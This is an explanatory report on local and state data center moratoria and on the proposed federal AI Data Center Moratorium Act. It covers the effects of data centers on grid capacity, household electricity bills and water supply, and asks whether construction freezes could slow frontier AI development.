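# Local data center moratoria over electricity, water and grid strain, and whether they can slow frontier AI

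## What a data center moratorium is and what it can stop

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their electrical and cooling equipment. A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting, approving or connecting new data centers, usually while officials write new rules. Cities, counties, states and electricity companies have imposed such halts since 2019, mostly for local reasons such as strained grids, household bills and water supply. Data centers also hold the chips that AI companies use to build and run their most capable systems, known as frontier AI, which raises the question of whether these halts can restrain frontier AI too.

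A large data center needs approval from several bodies. A moratorium blocks only one or two of those approvals, and a project that already has them usually goes ahead.

### Training, running, and what both need

AI companies use data centers to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the trained model to answer requests. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, points out that serving millions of users takes huge amounts of computing power even after training has ended.

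Training and inference load a grid differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li et al., 2026) compares training to a large and fairly steady industrial customer. The chips run at or near full power for days to months, although demand can fall toward a fifth or a quarter of the maximum within seconds when the chips stop to exchange results. Demand from inference follows users' daily and weekly activity, and an operator cannot delay a request without making somebody wait.

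Both jobs need a building that can supply AI chips with a great deal of power in a small space and remove the heat they produce before the hardware fails. Mughees and colleagues estimate that one rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system, a cabinet of 72 AI chips, draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, and that cooling and electrical losses take roughly 9 to 17 percent of an efficient site's energy. On those numbers, a 200-megawatt (MW) site could power about 700 to 950 racks, or 50,000 to 70,000 chips, and somewhat fewer after accounting for storage and networking. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 chips of an earlier generation, so one 200 MW project is large enough that it could matter to a frontier developer.

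### Power, energy and water

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured here in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total used over a period, so a site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. A site that drew 200 MW all year would use 200 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 1.75 million megawatt-hours. Scott equates the yearly use of a 100 MW site with that of 81,000 homes, which would put the 200 MW site at about 162,000 homes. Both figures for the 200 MW site are upper limits because they are based on full load all year.

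Peak demand, the most power that customers draw at any one moment, often matters more for a grid than the yearly total, because power plants have to meet that peak and wires and transformers have to carry it. Mughees and colleagues explain that a region with plenty of generation may still have little secure capacity where a campus wants to connect, since the limit there may be a transmission line or a transformer. A data center can therefore add little to a country's annual consumption and still need more power than the local substation can supply.

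Water use is also measured in two ways. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains, and consumption is the part that is not returned. Scott notes that thermal power plants account for about 41 percent of American withdrawals but return much of that water to the source, whereas data centers consume water mainly through evaporation in their cooling systems. She gives an estimate of 5 million gallons a day for a very large site. Whether a data center or a power plant uses more water can therefore depend on the measure chosen.

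### One 200 MW project, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200 MW campus in an American county. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* says such sites typically fall under state and local jurisdiction, with some federal approvals also required. Many of the reviews overlap, according to a paper from the Utah Legislature, so the steps have no strict order.

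A developer first needs land, and governments can refuse to sell or lease land they own. In September 2026 Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told state agencies to stop work on sales, leases and rights-of-way for new data centers on state land, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). Developers can easily get around such a refusal by using private land. Kotek had already stopped a data center on prison-department land in Salem that March, and its developers then submitted plans for one on private land.

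The next step is zoning, the local rules on which uses may go where. If the rules already allow data centers on the site, officials mostly check the plans against existing standards. Otherwise, the developer may need a rezoning or a special use permit, with public hearings, according to *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from AGC, a contractors' association. An elected council or county board can reject the request. This step is also slow. For Maryland, a chart in the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) lists 12 to 24 months for a rezoning, then 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan and 6 to 9 for a site plan.

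The campus also needs a grid connection, meaning the agreement and equipment that let it draw a stated amount of power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) notes that data centers have generally bought their electricity from the local utility. The developer files a request and joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for a decision. The utility or grid operator can refuse or postpone the request. The state regulator is also involved because data centers are end customers, and states keep the primary authority over the terms on which end customers get power, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer can try to avoid the queue with on-site generation (its own power plant or batteries), but that requires further permits, some of them federal.

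The project needs water from either a utility with spare capacity or its own source. Using its own source involves a state agency. Maryland requires a permit to take water, and Utah's Division of Water Rights becomes involved in some projects, according to a table from the Utah Legislature.

Environmental permits come mostly from the state too. The Southern Environmental Law Center reports that a large data center can have dozens or even hundreds of diesel generators for power cuts. Their exhaust can bring the site under air pollution rules. Wastewater and stormwater need separate permits, and work in streams or wetlands may also need approval from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

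Construction is the last stage. Building and fire officials can still withhold a permit, but the Maryland chart lists only one or two months for this step, and little is left to dispute by then. The developer may also have vested rights, which legally protect projects that were already approved or far advanced when the rules changed.

### Four instruments

A zoning moratorium pauses local approval of new data centers. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys 222 American moratoria, about 207 of which cover data centers. It defines a moratorium legally as a temporary prohibition on development that is tied to an active planning process and addresses identified concerns. Bommarito argues that a measure lacking any of these elements is really a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. Local governments impose moratoria either by temporarily amending their zoning rules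 or by using their general power to protect health and safety. The median length is 365 days.

A moratorium can leave the project that prompted it under consideration. DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped approving new data center permits in July 2025 over worries about a proposed campus in Ellenwood, and later extended the pause to June 2026. But CBS News' *DeKalb leaders extend data center moratorium to June* reported that commissioners still planned to vote on the Ellenwood application in January.

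Zoning pauses normally leave operating and approved projects alone, even though many contain no written exemption for them. Bommarito advises local governments to exempt operating sites, approved projects and substantially complete applications. Of the 348 texts he analyzed, 77 percent had no exemptions and 59 percent did not define the restricted use. Without an exemption, an approved project must rely on state vested-rights law, and a small one may have no protection.

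Refusing a grid connection stops the same project without changing its zoning. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, turned away new requests from large customers between 2023 and 2025, then reopened under revised terms, as Bommarito recounts. The freeze around Dublin also worked by refusing connections. This kind of freeze doesn't affect customers who already have a connection, and normally doesn't affect those too small to count as a large load. A developer with zoning approval but no connection would have to generate power on site, if it can get the fuel and permits.

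A state can pause permits through its environmental agency. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suspended discretionary state environmental permits for any data center able to use 50 MW or more. According to the National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, the order exempts applications that the agency had already deemed complete, projects that need only local permits, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research. The order has no fixed end date and lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gave its length as up to one year.

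Oregon Governor Kotek came close to imposing a statewide data center moratorium by withholding permits. When she closed state land to data centers in September, her office said the state had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium. A month later, she told the environmental agency to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. According to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), most very large sites could not be built without those permits, on public or private land.

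A lasting cap or ban on data centers above a certain size changes the permanent rules, so it is not a moratorium by Bommarito's definition. The usual American limit is 25 MW. For example, an amendment in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, prohibits building data centers whose electrical demand or peak load exceeds that figure, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Some places base the limit on water use instead. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

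Smaller sites stay legal under such caps, and state law often protects sites with approvals. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) records a dispute over the 25 MW threshold. Defenders see it as the size of a normal data center, while critics say it is hard to measure and based on outdated averages. The critics have a point about the averages, since industry experts cited by Scott put the average American data center at 40 MW in 2025 and expect it to reach 60 MW by 2028.

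These rules set thresholds in megawatts or gallons, not AI capability, and grant exemptions based on how far a project's paperwork has progressed or on the site's general purpose. A ban with a 25 MW threshold would cover a 200 MW campus whether it trained frontier models or stored family photographs, and would not cover a 20 MW site whatever its use. These rules can therefore affect frontier AI only indirectly, by changing how many large sites get built and how soon.

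### From 2019 to the votes of November 2026

The first halts came in 2019 in Amsterdam and Singapore, followed by a four-year freeze on new grid connections around Dublin. Such measures were sporadic in the United States before 2022, when New York State paused some cryptocurrency mining for two years. The utility halt in Ohio began in 2023. Bommarito counts 59 American moratoria in 2025 and another 130 in the first four months of 2026, though the count includes some pending proposals. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state with a statewide data center pause. Oregon closed its state land to data centers in September and its permit office in October. According to the National Law Review, voters in ten states backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local measures on November 3. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide on further measures in December.

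## The case for local limits: power supply, household bills and water

Worries about electricity and water lie behind most of the American opposition to data centers, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*. Aurora, Illinois, a large suburb of Chicago, paused data center development for 180 days in the fall of 2025 after residents complained about their power bills, among other things. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, before developers had shown much interest, to give itself time to write rules. Jon Green, a county supervisor, doubted that a responsible data center could make money there. He said a project might not be profitable if the county required 40 wind turbines and 160 acres of solar panels to power it.

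Some local officials regard spare capacity as something the community owns. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a complaint by a representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, that data centers were "taking up the community wealth". A town pays for its treatment plant and pipes over decades and keeps some capacity for new homes and businesses, but one large customer can use up all of that spare capacity.

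Environmental groups share the concern about bills and also care where the power comes from. In its 2026 statement *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, the Natural Resources Defense Council called for better management of data center growth and for new clean supply. In *Beyond PUE*, Sultana and Ahmed (2026) report that at least 833 activist groups across 49 states opposed data centers by mid-2026. These objections apply regardless of what the data centers are used for.

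### How a large new load raises other customers' bills

A household's electricity bill pays for energy, for the wires that deliver it and, in some regions, for keeping enough power plants available. A data center can raise each of these costs for other customers.

Grid upgrades are the simplest example of how a data center can raise household bills. A 200 MW campus may need a new substation or a stronger transmission line. A utility usually recovers the cost of these upgrades from its customers through regulated charges, so if the campus pays less than its upgrades cost, households and other businesses pay the rest.

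Capacity prices spread the effect much further. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid across 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year, normally three years ahead. PJM decides how much capacity to buy using a demand forecast, and it pays all the successful plant owners in an area the same price. If the forecast grows by 5 percent while the supply of plants hardly changes, the price rises for all the capacity PJM buys, including the large majority that existing customers needed anyway. Neighbors' bills can therefore rise even if a data center pays for every megawatt it uses.

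The price of capacity on the PJM grid rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) for New Jersey's utility regulator. It has been at least $325 in every auction since, and would have gone higher without a price cap. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by about 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues regard data centers as the main cause of the region's supply risk, but they also blame slow permits, scarce equipment and investors' doubts about how much of the forecast demand is real.

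New generating capacity also takes time to build. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, compared American counties from 2010 to 2024 and found the sharpest rise in new capacity three years after a county's first data center. The estimate for that year is too imprecise to rule out no rise, but three years is about how long a large power plant takes to build and connect. In the meantime, old and new customers compete for power from existing plants.

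Suppose a household needs 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) of capacity at the grid's busiest hour. At an auction price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, that capacity costs 0.003 × $28.92 × 365, or about $32 a year. At $325, it costs about $356, an increase of $324 a year, or $27 a month.

Data centers caused only part of that. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to them, or 38 percent. At that share, data centers would add about $135 a year, or $11 a month, to the household's bills. This estimate is probably too high, because data centers will pay part of the $6.3 billion themselves. PJM (2026) also notes that the auction price doesn't apply to demand that suppliers have already covered with their own plants or private contracts.

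Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that data center load had made up 9 percent of PJM's total wholesale costs so far that year. Total costs had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion.

Customers can also end up paying for capacity they don't need if planned data centers are never built. Utility Dive reported from the monitor's analysis that about $6.2 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's December 2025 auction related to data centers that nobody had built yet. In November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates (officials who represent households and businesses in utility cases) urged PJM to delay its next auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They warned of billions in unnecessary costs (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

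A utility that builds its own plants runs the same risk for longer. If it spends $1 billion on a gas plant for a campus that ends up using half the expected power, it still has to recover the full $1 billion. Unless the campus signed a contract that covers the shortfall, the utility will ask its other customers to pay it over the life of the plant.

### Have data centers raised bills so far?

Studies of past prices mostly find that data centers have not raised household bills, at least outside PJM's region. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) make the strongest claim in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, where they conclude that data centers lowered residential rates. Their explanation is that much of a power system's cost is fixed. If a utility spreads $100 million of fixed costs over 1 billion kilowatt-hours, those costs add 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour. If a data center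 increases sales by 10 percent and needs little new equipment, that falls to about 9 cents.

Comparing electricity prices in states with many and few data centers would not show how data centers affect prices, because developers may choose states where power was going to stay cheap anyway. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They argue that this length affects where data centers are built but has no separate effect on electricity prices after adjusting for population and economic output. They estimate that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent. From 2019 to 2024, the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160 percent, which would have cut rates by about 6 percent.

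This result is uncertain, partly because the highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly. Watten and colleagues ran a test designed for that problem, and it still rejected a price increase. Highways could also have affected electricity prices in other ways, such as through the industries and suburbs that grew along them. More importantly, the result depends on companies being able to build new power plants and lines when demand rises, and Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse the effect. Their data end in 2024, before PJM's ninefold price increase took effect in June 2025.

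Other studies of past data have found similar results. AEI's commentary *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* reports that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found growth in electricity demand was associated with lower retail prices, but it warns that the pattern might not last. The consultancy E3's review, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), says PJM was the exception. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found rates rose slightly on average across a subset of counties after their first data center arrived.

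Researchers at Rutgers (2026) found that household bills were about $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average of $164, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When they compared only places with similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to about $0.90 and was no longer statistically significant. But comparing ZIP codes can easily miss the effect that matters. The researchers explain that utilities set rates across a whole service territory, so a data center that raises everybody's bill equally would create no difference between its own ZIP code and the next one.

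The national pattern may be changing. Average electricity prices mostly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose faster in 2025, according to *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. The paper attributes the change to several regional factors, not to demand growth alone. Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* reports that residential rates rose 6 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation.

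Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the Texas grid in 2030 with 371 announced data centers that together draw 38,900 MW. In their main case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour during the summer season. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more each month, about $11.20 from higher wholesale prices and $5.20 from transmission charges. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses, and falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centers.

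Developers will probably not build everything they have announced, so 38,900 MW may be too high. But the wholesale part of the increase doesn't shrink in proportion to the load. It is 1.12 cents with all the announced load, 0.71 cents with half of it and 0.67 cents with a quarter.

Wholesale electricity prices apply across a whole region, so households in a county that turns away a data center campus will still pay more if the campus goes elsewhere on the same grid. Concern about household bills is therefore a better argument for action by states and grid operators than for a county moratorium.

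The argument from local supply does not have this weakness. Zhou and colleagues placed the same 5,000 MW load at different points on the Texas grid without adding any infrastructure. Over the season, the grid fell about 35,000 megawatt-hours short with the load near Houston and 18.7 million megawatt-hours short with it at Childress, in the northwest of the state. Refusing a connection at a place like Childress prevents a shortage that the same project might not cause elsewhere.

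### Why the hottest day matters for water

A public water system has to meet demand on the busiest day of the year, with some left over for fires and droughts. Data centers that cool by evaporation use most of their water in hot weather, when lawns and households also need more. Engineers define the peaking factor as the highest day's use divided by the average day's. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers have peaking factors of about 3 to 10, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for other customers taken together.

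One planned AI data center in Wisconsin shows how far peak water demand can exceed average use. It is expected to use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, because the cool climate means it needs water for at most 480 hours a year. But the project requested that the local system reserve 700,000 gallons a day, about 30 times as much. The annual total would look harmless in a company report, but the town would still have to set aside enough pipe and treatment capacity for the peak.

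Many towns can't spare the water a large data center needs. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing equipment with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. A campus with 200 MW of equipment would therefore generally need roughly 1 to 5 million gallons on a peak day. The figures below are from the Environmental Protection Agency's latest national survey, from 2006, as reported by Han and colleagues.

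| People served by the water system | Average spare treatment capacity (million gallons a day) |
|---|---|
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 0.84 |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 2.48 |
| 100,001 to 500,000 | 3.86 |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 |

The survey is old, but Han and colleagues think conditions now are similar or worse. A new customer can't use all the spare capacity in the table, because a utility may have promised some of it to others, and a pipe or pump may be too small. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, had 0.65 million gallons a day reserved for new large users in March 2026.

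To estimate the national need, Han and colleagues used the 2024 reports of five large technology companies and seven firms that rent out data center space to calculate how much water the industry uses per unit of computing energy. They projected the industry's growth to 2030 in a low and a high case, and used peaking factors from public records to convert annual use into peak daily demand.

If data centers keep using as much water per unit of energy as they did in 2024, American utilities would need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity between 2024 and 2030. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If data centers cut their water use per unit of energy by 10 percent every year, the range falls to 227 to 604 million. Han and colleagues value the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion without the cuts and $2 billion to $24 billion with them.

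The peaking factors are the least certain part of the estimate because operators rarely publish their peak use. For a data center in Iowa, for example, only monthly figures were available. The highest month was 4.3 times the average, and multiplying this by a standard planning factor of 1.5 gave a daily peaking factor of about 6.5. The sample also covers only 22 percent of the data center rental industry, compared with 86 percent for the large technology companies. The results are better read as a rough estimate of scale than as a forecast.

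### Saving water by using more power

A data center can avoid most of this demand by using dry cooling. An evaporative system lets some of its water turn to vapor, which carries heat away. A dry system uses fans to blow outside air over pipes, like a car radiator. It needs almost no water, but it works less well in hot air and so uses more electricity.

Company disclosures cited by Han and colleagues suggest that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. On those figures, an air-cooled site drawing 200 MW on a hot afternoon would need 130 to 150 MW with evaporative cooling. The saving is smaller over a full year. Of two Nevada sites run by the same company, the mostly air-cooled one used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more total energy for the same computing.

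A town that refuses to supply water to a data center may add to the load on the grid when the grid has the least to spare. Many operators now compromise by using dry cooling for most of the year and evaporative cooling on the hottest days. This saves a lot of water overall but does much less to reduce peak water demand, which the water utility has to plan for.

The phrase "closed-loop cooling", common in developers' presentations, can be misleading because it often refers only to the liquid that circulates past the servers. The building still has to release the servers' heat outdoors, and may do so by evaporating water. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana data center that has a closed loop but has still secured 8 million gallons of water a day for hot weather. The extra supply may not be ready until 2031, and the site may not be able to run at full capacity before then.

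### Is the water complaint simply wrong?

The country is not going to run out of water because of data centers. Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from American public water systems in 2030 if current practice continues. Public systems account for a small part of total withdrawals, since irrigation and thermal power plants take about 85 percent of the water withdrawn in the contiguous United States. Data centers' share of consumption, meaning water that public systems' customers use and don't return, is higher, at 4 to 7 percent, because data centers evaporate about three quarters of the water they take.

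Not every large data center needs a great deal of water. Developers of Project Cardinal, a 14-building campus in Yorkville, Illinois, first projected that it would use 500,000 gallons a day. By July 2026, the projection had fallen to 42,500 with an air-cooled design, according to Sultana and Ahmed. Heatmap reports that opponents often cite viral stories of households near data centers losing their water. In its view, people sometimes overstate the harm and sometimes understate it.

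The complaint about water is much stronger for particular towns. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and moving water between distant ones is rarely practical. In Newton County, a data center applicant reportedly requested about 6 million gallons a day, more than the existing system could provide. Unless the county finds outside money, upgrades for industrial demand and future growth could raise water rates by 33 percent over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2 percent a year.

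Losing water to evaporation is also a problem in dry regions. Sultana and Ahmed cite an estimate that 40 percent of American data centers are in areas of high or extreme water stress. In these areas, total yearly water use matters as well as peak use. According to Han and colleagues, more than half of California's urban water suppliers report no annual surplus.

Data centers' electricity use is also small in total but large in some places. They used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 but about 20 percent of Ireland's, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026). Almost half of American data center capacity is in five regions.

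Some developers address local water complaints by paying for new capacity. One company pledged up to $400 million for water infrastructure in Louisiana, and a request for 1.2 million gallons a day in a small Wisconsin town led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. But construction takes years, and finding and developing a new source can take 20 years or more. If money can solve the problem in time, the town has good reason to set conditions but little reason to impose a permanent ban.

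### Secrecy, generators and noise

Residents often have trouble finding out how much power and water a proposed data center will use. Officials who negotiate with a developer may have signed a nondisclosure agreement, which can bar them from revealing the company's name or its expected demand. Han and colleagues found that the amount of water a utility has allocated to a data center is often confidential for business reasons. A council may therefore have to vote on a project even though residents can't check its largest effects.

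The industry usually measures a data center's efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. PUE doesn't measure whether the local aquifer or substation can support the site. Sultana and Ahmed propose a quarterly audit that would score each data center out of 100. Water would count for 25 percent of the score, energy efficiency, carbon and local disclosure for 20 percent each, and compliance with regulations for 15 percent, with more weight on water in dry areas. A serious unresolved violation would cap the total at 40, so that good results elsewhere couldn't hide it.

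The audit also grades how well anyone can verify the numbers, from level 0, where the public has no data, to level 4, where an independent auditor can read the meters directly. Project Cardinal reaches level 2 because Yorkville can penalize it for using more than 71,400 gallons in a day but has no independent metering. A Meta data center in DeKalb, Illinois, reaches level 3 because the city reads its water meter and enforces a limit of 200,000 gallons a day, but doesn't publish the readings. The audit found no public water limit or metering plan for a 600 MW project that the Sangamon County board approved 17 to 10 in April 2026.

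They could not complete the audit for any of the three from public records, which supports their point about secrecy but also leaves the scoring system untested. They chose the weights using their own judgment, based on a few Illinois disputes. The audit also scores one site at a time, so a county could host five well-rated data centers and still run short of water.

Ma notes that neighbors also object to noise and to exhaust from backup generators. These can be serious problems for people living next to a site, but they fade with distance. Ordinary permit conditions, such as sound limits, wider buffers and restrictions on generator testing, can also deal with much of the problem. Noise and exhaust alone are therefore a weaker reason to stop every project in a county.

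### Why officials want a pause

A council that reviews applications one by one to reject the bad ones has to apply the rules it already has, and many zoning codes don't mention data centers. If the code treats a data center as an ordinary warehouse or office, officials may have no legal ground to ask about peak water use or generator noise. The project may also gain vested rights before any new rules are ready. Johnson County avoided that risk by acting before it had an application to judge.

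Officials who review projects one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a town has 2 million gallons of water a day to spare and receives three applications for 0.9 million each, each would pass on its own, but the first two would leave only 0.2 million for the third or for new housing. Loudoun Water in Northern Virginia serves more than 300,000 people and many data centers. Han and colleagues calculate that it could have run out of spare capacity on the hottest days if all of those data centers had used evaporative cooling. A pause lets officials decide how much capacity to give data centers in total before they approve individual projects.

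They can also use the time to set technical requirements and get better information. Project Cardinal's water projection changed three times in less than a year of public filings and reports, so a council voting on an early version would have judged a very different project. In 2022, West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa said it would consider new data centers only if they could show technology that significantly reduced their peak water use.

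These reasons justify a pause only while officials are developing new rules. Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a one-year moratorium in April 2026 over expected energy and water demand. Sultana and Ahmed point out that the county will need a way to decide on projects when the moratorium comes up for review, and suggest writing their audit into permit conditions. If the county has no new rules by then, its powers over the same applications will be as limited as before.

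## The case for freezing construction to slow AI, and objections from people who share the aim

Counties can pause data centers over water or household bills without taking a position on AI, but some people want to freeze construction because they think AI is advancing too fast for governments to control, and buildings look like the easiest part of it to stop. Their main proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced on March 25, 2026. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to VTDigger's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production* (2026).

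On the day of the bill's launch, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber of Congress. But the bill has divided people who want AI slowed or regulated, and many of their arguments apply to local freezes too.

### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data center in two ways. A site of any size counts if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or pipes liquid to individual pieces of hardware.

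That second test covers far more than frontier AI. A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system draws roughly ten times the 20-kilowatt limit, but ordinary business and cloud data centers have the same features, objects Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the technology policy group Public Knowledge, in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser adds that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. But a test based on equipment is hard to evade, because a developer can't avoid it by describing an AI campus as a cloud storage site.

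The freeze would ban both new construction and upgrades, including work already under way. It would therefore stop a half-built campus that had all its permits, whereas American zoning pauses normally let such projects continue.

The freeze would have no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
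- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies.
- New data centers don't raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs. The communities they affect can reject them.

Even then, the freeze would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), said this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. Read literally, "comparable" covers the conditions on subsidies and union jobs, so a country with strict safety reviews might not qualify if it subsidizes data centers. Purser objects that the United States would use its lead in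 chips to push its own labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners.

The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's power, water, pollution, noise, finances and wages, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The reports would not have to include the number of chips at a site or the models trained there, which would be the most useful facts for anyone trying to slow frontier AI.

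The bill opens with warnings from AI researchers and executives. Ten statements describe the dangers, and six of those are at least partly about lost jobs. Only one, by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, includes a probability that AI wipes out humanity, which he estimates at 10 to 20 percent. A second group of statements supports slowing down. It includes the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

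The same group includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but both said they would support a slowdown if other countries slowed down too. Their statements support an international agreement more than a freeze in one country.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Sanders's office had listed "the future of humanity" among the things the bill would protect. The Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead, but still quotes her on AI's "existential harm".

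### Why a building freeze might slow AI

The argument for using buildings as a brake has four premises:

1. Companies need new data centers to keep building more capable AI.
2. Data centers are easy to see and cannot go up without permission.
3. The public already supports limits on them.
4. Governments can use the time gained to write rules for AI.

Companies act as if they need new buildings. The bill cites a Meta data center in Louisiana that is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. But a freeze would slow AI only if companies also couldn't make much progress with the data centers they already have, and many of the objections start by questioning that condition.

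Buildings are hard to hide once construction starts, but developers can conceal a great deal before that. In *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, Ruddock (2025) describes an Amazon project near Tucson, Arizona, whose developers negotiated with county officials for more than a year under a nondisclosure agreement. Residents learned of the project only weeks before officials voted to rezone the land. In Memphis, environmental lawyers had to fly over a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI with a thermal camera to see how many turbines were running without permits. Learning what a data center's chips are doing is even harder, because a site that trains a frontier model can look the same from the outside as one that runs older models for customers.

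Public support for limits on data centers is strong. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, nearly half of them strongly. It also reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in November. The National Law Review's count is slightly lower, at 40 of 41 local measures.

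This support grew quickly. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea at the time. Within months other groups had joined, and about a dozen states were considering pauses. People who want to slow AI can therefore join a movement that is already winning votes. But Gallup asked about construction nearby, and people can oppose a data center next door without wanting a national freeze or slower AI.

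Any time gained has to lead to rules, and the bill tries to ensure this by freezing construction until Congress acts. Companies can now keep building without AI legislation, but under the freeze they would have a reason to want it.

AI companies and their investors could also lobby to repeal the freeze, which would take a single short law with no safeguards in it. Some critics who share Sanders's fears expect them to succeed. The freeze would give Congress leverage only as long as a majority preferred keeping it to repealing it, and a majority that determined might be able to pass AI rules without a freeze.

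Local moratoria offer leverage on a smaller scale. A Maryland organizer whom Ruddock quotes thinks communities need to keep the power to tell a business it can't operate there.

### AI Now's case for a national pause

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, also wants a national freeze, but for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a collective action problem in which no place can protect itself by acting alone, partly because electricity costs spread across a shared grid.

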